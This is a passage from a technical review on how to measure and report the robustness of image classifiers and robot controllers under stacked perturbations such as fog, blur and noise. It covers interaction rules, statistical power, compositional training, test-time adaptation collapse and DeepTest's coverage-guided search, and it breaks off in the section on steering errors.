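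Results for single perturbations do not show whether losses in vision models are better measured in points or as a fraction of the clean score. Michaelis and colleagues raised Faster R-CNN's clean average precision on COCO from 36.3 to 41.3 by giving it a larger network for extracting image features, and its average loss under perturbation stayed at about 18 points. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a more elaborate final stage, reached a similar clean score of 41.2 but lost 20.5 points, about half its clean score, as the basic detector had. The loss therefore stayed constant in points with the larger network but as a fraction with the more elaborate final stage. The overlap argument also does not apply directly to these scores, because average precision is not a share of images.

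### When the choice of rule matters

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the formulas for all three scales and note that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly states that if two factors both affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale is therefore nearly uninformative.

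Rules for predicting a combined effect from its parts can disagree widely. In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) compared five such rules, including the additive and multiplicative ones, over 250,000 simulated cases. The median gap between the highest and lowest predicted death rates was 44 percentage points. They then reanalysed 121 experiments and found that 54% of the measured effects fell within the range of the five predictions. For those effects, the choice of rule determines whether the combination counts as worse than predicted.

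When both perturbations lower accuracy, the multiplicative prediction is always the highest of the three, so "worse than the multiplicative prediction" is the easiest claim to support. It exceeds the additive prediction by the product of the two drops divided by the clean accuracy, here 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.95, or 9.2 points. All three rules give the same verdict for a score above 44.2% (milder than predicted) or below 15.6% (worse than predicted).

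Suppose blur lowers accuracy on clean images from 95% to 70% but raises it on noisy images from 50% to 60%, because it smooths the noise. On any scale that keeps scores in the same order, blur will still lower the score on clean images and raise it on noisy ones, so no such rescaling can make the two effects equal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains this for genes and environments.

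The multiplicative rule also gives different results for successes and errors. Applying it to the example's error rates of 5%, 40% and 30% predicts an error rate of 240%. Pimentel and colleagues show that the rule matches the assumption of independent failures only when it is applied to survival, which corresponds to accuracy. The additive rule gives the same answer for successes and errors, but it can predict an accuracy below zero.

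Analysts often let their software set the rule without noticing. The interaction term in a standard logistic regression tests the log-odds rule, and in the example it would be +1.29, even though the multiplicative interaction is negative. Pimentel and colleagues recommend choosing the rule beforehand and calculating the interaction from the fitted model's predictions. They cite a review in which about a third of marine studies took logarithms of their data, which imposes the multiplicative rule, but discussed the results as if they had tested the additive rule. Among evaluations of language models, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) states its additive rule explicitly as a formula.

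### The compositionality gap

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, proposed a measure for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. They call it the compositionality gap. Let $D_i$ be 1 if perturbation $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $D_j$ in the same way. The gap is the covariance of the two among successful trials:

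$$\Delta_{ij} = P(D_i{=}1, D_j{=}1 \mid \text{success}) - P(D_i{=}1 \mid \text{success})\,P(D_j{=}1 \mid \text{success}).$$

If each of the four conditions has the same number of trials, a condition's share of the successes is its success rate divided by the sum of all four, $S = s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11}$. So

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}S - (s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}.$$

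Multiplying out the numerator cancels every term except two:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

The gap is negative exactly when $s_{11} < s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, so its sign tests the multiplicative rule. In the example, the gap is (0.95 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.70) / 2.65² = −0.04 / 7.02, or about −0.006.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because it would be only −0.083 even if the classifier failed on every image with both perturbations. It is easier to understand the −0.006 as a shortfall of 4.2 percentage points. Fei and colleagues read the negative gaps they measured as evidence of interaction effects, but the gap can be negative even when the additive interaction is positive, as it is here.

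### Following individual images

The overlap of failures is measurable if the same images appear in every condition. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, use this design for simulated robots. They split the difference between the combined success rate and the product of the single rates into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = (S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}}) + (S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}}).$$

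$S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all perturbations present, $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the success rates under each perturbation alone, and $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of cases that succeed under each perturbation when tested separately. The first bracket measures how much the failures under individual perturbations overlap. The second measures what changes when the perturbations occur together.

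In the fog example, $S_{\text{indep}}$ is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. Suppose that 45% of the photographs pass both single tests. The overlap term is then +3 points and the combined effect is −5. That 5-point loss could be the net result of two groups. Sawada and Kasahara call photographs that pass both single tests but fail the combined one emergent failures, and those that fail at least one single test but pass the combined one compensated successes. Here, 8% could be emergent failures and 3% compensated successes. The two can cancel almost completely. For one robot controller at medium severity, Sawada and Kasahara found 13.50% emergent failures and 13.75% compensated successes, a net change of 0.25 points.

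The prediction multiplies the success rates under each perturbation without dividing by the clean success rate, which matters when there are many perturbations. With a clean rate of 95%, six perturbations that had no effect would give a predicted success rate of 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. If the same 5% of cases failed every time, the actual rate would still be 95%, and the overlap term would make up the difference. A positive overlap term therefore does not by itself mean that the perturbations share weaknesses.

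An added perturbation can correct a model's error even if the model isn't robust. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger perturbations did more damage to answers that were originally correct but also moved some wrong answers towards the right one, and attributes this to instability. Damage can also leave accuracy unchanged. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, point out that an answer can stay correct while its confidence falls below the level at which the system accepts it.

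### Scores near the floor

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy on average, so a model's score is unlikely to fall far below that. Suppose a vision-language model scores 80% on clean images, 35% in fog, 35% under blur and 25% under both. The additive rule predicts −10% for the combination, the multiplicative rule 15.3% and the log-odds rule 6.8%. All three predictions are below 25%, so the combination looks milder than predicted, even though the model does no better than guessing.

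One remedy is to rescale the scores so that chance becomes zero before applying a rule. With a chance rate $g$, the rescaled score is $(p-g)/(1-g)$. The multiplicative rule then predicts 26.8% on the original scale. The measured score is now slightly below the prediction, but the prediction is only 1.8 points above chance, so this test could hardly have detected even a large harmful interaction. Weaker fog and blur would make a better test because the predicted score would be further above chance.

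The same problem arises even without guessing. One of Sawada and Kasahara's controllers already failed almost every time when the instruction was reworded, so we can learn very little about the combined effect of all six perturbations from its success rate of 0% to 1.2% under them. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about video, warns that low clean accuracy may leave less room for a drop, so a smaller loss on harder questions does not prove greater robustness.

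Severe perturbations may also remove the answer from the image. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes a readability check because a null result is meaningless if the noise is too weak, and noise that is too strong destroys the evidence. A compound test needs this check on images with combined perturbations as well as on those with only one.

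### Matching severities

Comparing fog plus blur with fog plus noise is fair only if the blur and the noise are about equally strong. Test designers can match the two by software settings, visible change or loss of accuracy, and these methods give different results.

Settings are the weakest basis for comparing a combination with its parts. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting models, uses light, moderate and high levels for 23 perturbations. Defocus of distant areas worsened performance by 17.71% at the light level and 181.89% at the high level, while the effects of several other types changed much less between levels. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image and easier to see in a dark one. In a compound test,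 the second perturbation always acts on an altered image, so the same setting may not produce the same visible change as it did alone.

Shen and colleagues measure severity by how much visual information a perturbation removes, from none to all. On that scale, ImageNet-C's five levels cover only 33% of the range for motion blur and 59% for brightness, and almost none of its Gaussian noise images fall in the milder half. But matching perturbations by visible change does not make them equally difficult. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* calibrates its sensor perturbations with two measures of image similarity, yet reports that at severity 5 these are often harsher than the natural ones. Matching by a reference model's accuracy, as Press and colleagues did with ResNet-50, equalises difficulty for that model but perhaps not for others.

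With any method, the combined test must use the same settings as the single tests, or the measured interaction will include the effect of a change in severity. An interaction is also hard to detect when one of the perturbations is very weak. If blur lowers the score by only 3 points instead of 25, the additive and multiplicative predictions differ by 1.1 points, and detecting an interaction of that size requires a very large test.

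### Sample size and significance

An interaction is less certain than any of the scores behind it because it combines the random errors of all four. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a single score of 50% on 164 questions. For the additive interaction in the example, with $n$ separate images in each condition, the standard error is

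$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95(0.05) + 0.60(0.40) + 0.70(0.30) + 0.40(0.60)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.86}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,000 images per condition, the standard error of the additive interaction is 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of +5 runs from −0.3 to +10.3, so even its sign is uncertain. The multiplicative interaction of −4.2 has an interval from −8.4 to just above zero. Only the log-odds result is clear. An 80% chance of detecting an additive interaction of 5 points would require about 2,300 images per condition. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials of two treatments are often too small to detect interactions, and many image tests probably are too.

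Testing every condition on the same images usually helps, because much of the variation between easy and hard images cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever practical, and adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups. For example, a thousand frames from ten driving clips carry much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs. Sawada and Kasahara account for this grouping by repeatedly resampling their 40 tasks, keeping all the cases within each task together. They also reran the controllers that behave randomly, and one net effect shrank from −7 points to −3.

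The significance test has to match the rule and the data. Fei and colleagues applied a chi-square test to the numbers of successes in the four conditions and left out the failures, which overstates the uncertainty. With 2,000 independent trials and a 95% success rate, the number of successes has a standard error of about 10, but a test that uses only the count of 1,900 assumes a standard error of about 44. For the fog and blur scores with 2,000 trials each, their test gives a p-value of 0.08, while a test of the same multiplicative rule that includes the failures gives 0.006. Three of their 15 pairs missed the usual 0.05 threshold, but this is weak evidence that those pairs do not interact.

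Testing many pairs of perturbations can produce false positives. Fifteen perturbation types form 105 pairs, so about five would appear significant at the 0.05 level by chance even if none interacted. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes standard corrections for this and calculates the required sample size.

### One bad combination in a good average

An average across combinations can hide one that is much worse than predicted. If 19 of 20 combinations score 2 points better than predicted and one scores 38 points worse, the average interaction is zero, and the perturbations appear to combine as expected. The bad combination could be a condition that cars regularly drive in, such as rain at night.

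A measure of spread, such as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), shows that the scores vary but not which combination is responsible. Listing all the scores, or reporting the worst combination alongside the average, identifies it. The worst of many measured scores is usually worse than that combination's true score, because a combination is more likely to come last if chance lowered its result. It therefore needs a second test on new images.

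### What to report

A report of a compound test should state the clean score, every single score and the combined score, so that readers can apply a different rule. It should also name the prediction rule and when the researchers chose it, the order of the perturbations, their severities in terms of actual settings, and the uncertainty of the interaction itself. For the example, that takes a few lines:

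Accuracy was 95% on clean images, 60% with fog, 70% with motion blur, and 40% with fog followed by motion blur. Both corruptions were at severity 3 of ImageNet-C, and each condition used a separate set of 1,000 images. The multiplicative model, chosen before testing, predicted 44.2% accuracy for the combination (0.60 × 0.70 / 0.95). The interaction, which is the measured accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, was therefore −4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −8.4 to 0.0.

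## Controlled experiments with image classifiers

Two studies from 2023 tested image classifiers on stacked perturbations. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues trained networks on six perturbations one at a time, then tested them on up to six at once. Press and colleagues tested classifiers that keep updating themselves on the images they receive, using their stream in which one ImageNet-C perturbation gradually replaces another.

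In both studies, software added the perturbations to existing images, so the researchers could hold everything else constant. If a classifier recognises a dog in a noisy copy of a photograph and in a blurred copy, but not in a copy with both, the combination must be the cause. The researchers can then swap the order of the noise and the blur, or gradually strengthen the blur, without changing the underlying photograph. This is rarely possible with photographs taken in real bad weather, because the traffic, the light and the camera settings change along with the weather.

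Controlled stacking does not measure how often each mixture naturally occurs. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on fog with blur and 20% on snow with noise. It would average 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 74% in a place where fog with blur is nine times as common. Mason and colleagues chose their mixtures to cover every combination, and Press and colleagues drew theirs at random, so neither study's averages estimate accuracy on a real road.

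### Six perturbations, 160 combinations

Mason and colleagues used six perturbations, each at one fixed severity: a contrast change, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (scattered random pixels), inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl that twists the image around its centre. Together with the unaltered images, these gave seven training sets. The test sets contained 160 sequences of two to six different perturbations, and the networks saw none of these sequences during training.

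| Perturbations per image | Combinations | Possible orders | Orders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Three | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| Four | 15 | 360 | 30 |
| Five | 6 | 720 | 30 |
| Six | 1 | 720 | 30 |

The test includes every combination but only 160 of the 1,950 possible orders. Testing them all would have taken far more computation, and sequences of five or six perturbations would have made up almost three quarters of the results.

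Only contrast, blur and noise resemble faults that a camera produces. Inversion, rotation and swirl are not natural perturbations. Weather does not turn a street scene into its negative, and rotation can change the correct answer, since a handwritten N turned by 90 degrees looks like a Z. Contrast, blur and noise form six ordered pairs, and the test includes two orders of all three together, so only eight of the 160 sequences consist entirely of natural perturbations. The study therefore mainly provides evidence about how networks combine what they have learned, and only a little about how bad weather affects them.

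The team ran the experiment on three datasets: EMNIST (47 classes of handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) and FaceScrub (the faces of 388 people). They used a different network for each, from a small convolutional network for the characters to the much larger Inception-v3 for the faces.

### Three ways of training

In ordinary training, the network learns to classify images from all seven training sets at once, and it uses all its weights for every perturbation.

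Contrastive training adds a second objective, invariance, which means that the network should represent an image in the same way whichever perturbation it carries. Each training batch contains the same images under all seven conditions. Let $z_r^i$ be the network's internal representation of image $i$ under condition $r$, taken just before the output layer. For two conditions $r$ and $s$, the added loss is

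$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^i, z_s^i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^i, z_d^k)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $d$ runs over the conditions, $k$ runs over the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that Mason and colleagues set to 0.15. The loss is small when two versions of the same image have similar representations and different images have dissimilar ones. A weight, tuned for each dataset, balances this loss against the label-prediction loss.

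The modular approach gives each perturbation its own small set of layers. The team first trained a network on clean images and froze its weights. They then trained a blur module to turn the network's representation of a blurred image into its representation of the clean one, and did the same for each other perturbation. They chose each module's position in the network by trying every position for five rounds of training and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-back images with only that perturbation. For an inverted and blurred test image, the network runs both the inversion and blur modules.

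The modular network has an advantage over the other two because it is given labels for the perturbations in each test image. A car's computer would have to identify them itself and could make mistakes. Contrastive and modular training also both need clean and perturbed versions of the same image, which are easy to make in software but hard to collect in real weather.

### Accuracy as perturbations accumulate

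With one perturbation, all three approaches came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as the number of perturbations rose. Ordinary and contrastive training stayed far above chance with two perturbations and did fairly well with three, but they rarely beat chance with five or six. Chance is 10% for CIFAR-10, about 2% for EMNIST and 0.3% for FaceScrub.

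Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. The modular approach had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except FaceScrub with two perturbations, where contrastive training was marginally ahead.

The results for two perturbations are the most informative because some pairs destroy no information. For example, inverting an image and rotating it by 90 degrees is reversible. The ordinary and contrastive networks had learned to handle each change separately, but neither reached the accuracy of the clean-image network on any pair. For a reversible pair, the shortfall can only come from the network's failure to handle both changes together.

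Such a shortfall would count as a negative interaction under any of the usual prediction rules. If a network scores 90% on clean images and 88% and 87% under two single perturbations, the additive, multiplicative and log-odds rules all predict about 85% for the pair. But the networks were trained on the single perturbations and never on the pairs. This training raises the single scores relative to the combined ones, so the measured interaction includes the effect of unfamiliar pairs as well as any extra damage to the image. An off-the-shelf classifier trained on neither the single perturbations nor the pairs could show a smaller interaction.

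Scores for five and six perturbations provide little evidence of how the perturbations interact, because the networks were already near chance and Mason and colleagues report no human scores to show whether people could still recognise such images.

The modular approach's lead is less certain than it appears in the main charts. The team trained everything with three random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, and charted the seed whose results they considered most instructive. With another seed, the modular network did better on CIFAR-10 with five perturbations but substantially worse on FaceScrub. They attribute this mainly to the positions of the modules. Positions are selected using only single perturbations, and two positions that are almost equally good for those can differ greatly for combinations.

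### A-then-B against B-then-A

The order makes a real difference to the image for only four of these 15 pairs: noise with blur, noise with contrast, noise with swirl, and blur with swirl. For the other 11, it hardly changes the image. Rotation and swirl, for example, both turn pixels around the same centre, so they commute, and inversion commutes with a blur or with a contrast change around the image's mean. Ordinary and contrastive networks receive only the image, so each network's scores for the two orders should be nearly equal for these 11 pairs. An average over all 30 ordered pairs would therefore understate how much order can matter. Mason and colleagues chart each ordered pair separately but draw no general conclusion about which order is harder.

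For the modular network, order can matter even when the images are the same. Modules in earlier layers always run first, regardless of the order in which the perturbations were applied. That order only determines which module runs first when two share a position. If noise was added to a blurred image, the natural correction is to remove the noise and then the blur, but a network with its blur module in an earlier layer has to correct the blur first.

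Mason and colleagues also tried repairing the images before classifying them. They trained a separate network to remove each perturbation, ran the relevant networks in sequence and passed the result to a classifier. This method did relatively poorly on images with two or three perturbations, largely because the result depended on the order of the repairs. On images with more perturbations, it often beat all three of the main approaches, so higher scores than theirs are possible on these images.

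The order of perturbations can also change what an image depicts. In an example from the paper's appendix, shrinking an object and then blurring the picture resembles a distant object seen by someone with poor eyesight. Blurring first resembles an object with damaged edges that has moved away. The team left scaling out of the experiment for this reason.

### Why invariance did not carry over

Many methods for making networks robust encourage invariance, on the theory that a network which ignores the perturbations it knows will also ignore new ones. Mason and colleagues tested this by measuring individual neurons. Take the class that a neuron responds to most strongly, and let $a_i$ be its response to that class under condition $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, where the conditions are the clean images and each single perturbation in the combination. Let $a_{\text{comb}}$ be its response under the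 combination. The two scores are

$$I_e = 1 - \big(\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i\big), \qquad I_c = 1 - \min_i \big|a_i - a_{\text{comb}}\big| .$$

$I_e$ is the neuron's invariance to single perturbations, and $I_c$ measures how closely its response to the combination matches its nearest response to a single condition. In the paper's worked example from CIFAR-10, a neuron responds at 1.000 to clean images, 0.998 under the contrast change and 0.955 under blur. Its $I_e$ is 0.955, so it is almost perfectly invariant to each perturbation alone. Under contrast and blur together, its response drops by about a third to 0.638, and $I_c$ is only 0.683.

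Across the combinations on EMNIST, invariance to single perturbations had no meaningful correlation with accuracy. On some combinations where the modular network did best, it had lower invariance scores than the other networks. $I_c$ correlated strongly with accuracy, but this is almost true by definition, since a network is likely to classify an image correctly if it represents that image similarly to one it can classify. The pattern was broadly similar on the other datasets, although $I_e$ correlated positively with accuracy for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

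This is good evidence that invariance to single perturbations can fail to extend to combinations. It is weaker evidence about what strong invariance could achieve, because contrastive training raised $I_e$ only slightly. The team had tuned the contrastive loss weight on single perturbations, where large weights reduced accuracy.

Later work has tried to get the benefits of separate modules with fewer parameters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) reports training more than 5,000 vision models to study generalisation to new combinations. Its proposed design improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines and increased the number of parameters by 16%, compared with 600% for fully separated networks.

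### One perturbation fading into another

Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two perturbations to each image. The setting $(c_1, s_1, c_2, s_2)$ means perturbation $c_1$ at severity $s_1$, followed by $c_2$ at severity $s_2$. In a transition from motion blur to Gaussian noise, the image stream begins with blur alone. At each step, either the blur weakens by 0.25 or the noise strengthens by 0.25, until only noise is left. The noise then gives way to a third perturbation in the same way, and so on.

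Many paths lead from blur alone to noise alone. Press and colleagues had already measured ResNet-50's accuracy on every pair of perturbations at every combination of strengths. They used these measurements to select the path whose average accuracy came closest to a target of 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium or 2% for CCC-Hard. The stream shows 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each setting, depending on the speed. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random sequences of perturbations make 27 streams of 7.5 million images each.

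Transitions average 23 settings on Easy and 34 on Medium. On Hard, every transition has 41 settings, or 40 steps of 0.25, which add up to ten severity levels, so each must begin with one perturbation alone at severity 5 and end with the other alone at severity 5. ResNet-50 averages 18.0% accuracy on single perturbations at severity 5 but 1.5% on the Hard streams, so the mixtures between the two ends must be very difficult. Many of the objects are still visible, however, since a vision transformer, a different type of network, classified 22.0% of the Hard images correctly without any adaptation.

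The software always applies the outgoing perturbation first, so some transitions reverse the order in which the two effects would occur with a real camera. When JPEG compression changes to fog, for example, the software compresses the image before adding the fog. Excluding brightness, 73 of the 182 possible ordered pairs are reversed in this way.

CCC scores cannot show whether a combination is worse than its parts, because Press and colleagues kept the difficulty steady as the perturbations mixed. Their preparatory measurements could, because they include accuracy on clean images, under every single perturbation at 20 strengths and under every pair in both orders, which is everything needed to calculate interactions and order effects. With 5,000 images per setting, the standard error of an additive interaction would be at most 1.4 percentage points. The measurements cover all 105 pairs at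 every strength, but for only one network.

### How adapting classifiers collapse

Most test-time adaptation methods in the study adjust a network's batch normalisation layers, which bring the network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread. Fog shifts those signals, so the simplest method recalculates the mean and spread from each new batch of images. A method called Tent also changes the scale and shift that these layers apply afterwards. It has no labels to learn from, so it adjusts them to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions,

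$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. Low entropy means a confident prediction. This helps if the most likely class is usually right, but the network can also lower its entropy by becoming confident in wrong answers, which then affect how it handles the next batch.

Several methods try to prevent this. ETA skips images with uncertain predictions and images that resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the network and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step. Press and colleagues compared these methods with a deliberately simple one, RDumb, which runs ETA and resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 batches. These are the average accuracies of ResNet-50, in per cent:

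| Method | Single perturbations, severity 5 | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New mean and spread only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as performing worse than the same network without adaptation. By this standard, Tent and CoTTA collapsed on all three difficulty levels and ETA on two. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50, but it did with a vision transformer, which scored 42.0% on CCC-Medium without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb.

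The comparison does not show that stacking perturbations caused ETA's collapse, because CCC is also ten times as long as the stream of single perturbations on which ETA appeared stable. Length alone may explain the collapse. The two streams are otherwise similar in difficulty and rate of change: the single perturbations followed one another abruptly, and CCC-Medium at its middle speed roughly matches them on both measures. A stream as long and difficult as CCC, but with only one perturbation per image, would separate the effect of stacking from that of length.

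Collapse can occur without stacked perturbations. Press and colleagues reproduced it in a model with two input values and two classes. When they added moderate noise, lowering the entropy led to good predictions, and the predictions stayed good. When the noise was much stronger in a direction unrelated to the class, the predictions first improved, then became more confident but less accurate. Early gains therefore do not guarantee that adaptation is safe to leave running.

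Resets work because adaptation is fast. On four perturbation types reserved for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes only a short period of poor predictions. The exact interval matters little. On those types, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

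The resets also come every 1,000 batches regardless of what is happening in the images. At 64 images per batch, that is 64,000 images, which on CCC-Medium covers nearly two complete transitions at the fastest speed and little more than a third of one at the slowest. A reset may therefore discard useful adjustments halfway through a transition, or come long after the network has started to fail.

### Choosing when to reset

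*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when its predictions show signs of trouble, rather than at a fixed interval. It tracks the average and spread of the predictions' entropy and triggers a reset when the current value is unusually far from the average. On CCC-Medium streams of one million images, this raised average accuracy from 41.61% with RDumb to 44.20%. Most of the gain came at the fastest speed, where accuracy rose from 37.41% to 43.13%, while at the slowest speed it rose by only half a point. Partial resets, which moved the weights only some of the way back, gave almost no average improvement over RDumb.

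Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for a different warning sign, the tendency of a collapsing network to assign nearly everything to a few classes. They average the network's outputs over a batch, convert the result to probabilities $\hat{p}_c$ and calculate

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c .$$

This value rises towards zero as fewer classes dominate. When it exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers the further the value is above the average. The layers nearest the input keep their learned weights. An extra term in the loss pulls important weights back towards the values they had accumulated before the resets.

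Lim and colleagues added this scheme to ETA and to ROID, a more recent method that keeps mixing the original weights back into the adapted network. They reran every method in the same software, with these accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, periodic resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, adaptive resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
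| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The adaptive scheme helps most on CCC-Hard, where ROID scores 6.8 points higher with it than with periodic resets. On the easier streams, ROID does slightly worse with periodic resets than with none, probably because it already has a way of staying close to its original weights. Even in the best result on CCC-Hard, the classifier misclassifies almost four in five images.

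The best method also depends on the difficulty of the stream. With a vision transformer, REM scored 66.2% on CCC-Easy and 58.0% on CCC-Medium, compared with 61.5% and 53.6% for ROID with adaptive resets. On CCC-Hard, REM fell to 11.0%, below the unadapted network's 14.8%, while ROID with adaptive resets reached 28.1%. An engineer who tested only on the easier streams would choose REM and might not discover this drop until conditions became severe.

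A rise in $C_t$ could also be a false alarm, since a camera in a traffic jam records little except cars. Lim and colleagues tested this on a stream of single perturbations in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. ROID with adaptive resets scored 49.1%, compared with 49.5% when the classes arrived at random. They also randomly varied how fast the perturbations changed within a stream, since real weather changes at irregular rates. On one such version of CCC-Hard, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

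Adaptation can also worsen results on real photographs. In a survey, Maharana and colleagues compiled results for a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene, tested on fog, night, rain and snow in turn. The average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 56.7% without adaptation and 54.2% with Tent, a drop they attribute to the network's lack of batch normalisation layers. The best method raised the average to 62.2%. Night was the hardest condition for every method, and even the best reached only 45.5%.

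## Searching for harmful combinations and orders

There are too many combinations and orders of perturbations to test them all, and most perturbations can also vary continuously in strength, so testers have to choose which combinations to run. They can look for stacks that activate new parts of a network, pick a small set of tests that includes every pair of perturbations, or search for the most harmful stack for each image.

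### DeepTest and neuron coverage

In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks were Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity. The researchers altered recorded driving images in nine ways. Five changed the brightness or contrast, or added blur, fog or rain. The other four shifted, scaled, sheared or rotated the picture to imitate a different camera position.

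To decide which alterations to stack, they borrowed an idea from software testing. Programmers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because a faulty line can't cause an error until it runs. This measure is of little use for a neural network, where almost the same code runs for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. For a set of test images $T$ and a network with $N$ neurons, it is

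$$\mathrm{coverage}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$, scaled relative to its layer, and $t$ is a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set to 0.2. Even large test sets can leave many neurons inactive. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

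Tian and colleagues first checked whether different alterations activate different neurons. In Epoch, two alterations of the same photograph typically had only about a third of their activated neurons in common. In the part of Chauffeur that keeps a memory of earlier frames, they had nearly all of them in common. Because most of the networks responded differently to different alterations, the team expected stacks to raise coverage further, and searched for them as follows:

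1. Put the original photographs on a pile. Take the top image and start an empty list of successful alterations.
2. Take the first alteration from the list, or draw one at random if the list is empty. Draw the second at random, and draw a strength for each.
3. Apply both to the image, one after the other, and run the network.
4. If the result activates neurons that no earlier test image activated, keep it as a test, put it on top of the pile and add both alterations to the list.
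5. Otherwise, record a failed try. After a set number of failed tries, move on to the next image on the pile.

The search is greedy because it keeps any improvement and never goes back to compare alternatives. Kept images return to the pile, so an image can accumulate two alterations, then four, then six. The order of the alterations depends on the draw, and the search doesn't check whether a camera could have produced the result or whether the road is still visible.

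Starting from 100 photographs and seven of the nine alterations (without fog and rain), the search produced these levels of coverage:

| Network | Original photographs | 7,000 images, one alteration each | Stacked images from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image part | 46% | 75% | 88% (254 images) |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% (221 images) |
| Rambo, three parts | 44%, 30%, 97% | 57%, 58%, 97% | 64%, 70%, 98% (864 images) |

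In Epoch, 221 stacked images activated more neurons than 7,000 images with one alteration each. Tian and colleagues did not compare them with 221 randomly stacked images, so the gain may come from stacking rather than the guidance.

### Counting steering errors

Fog should not change the angle at which a driver would steer. This gave Tian and colleagues a way to detect errors without labelling every altered image. Software testers call such a rule, which relates the outputs for two versions of an input, a metamorphic relation. Demanding exactly the same angle would flag harmless differences, so they allowed some error:

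$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}} .$$

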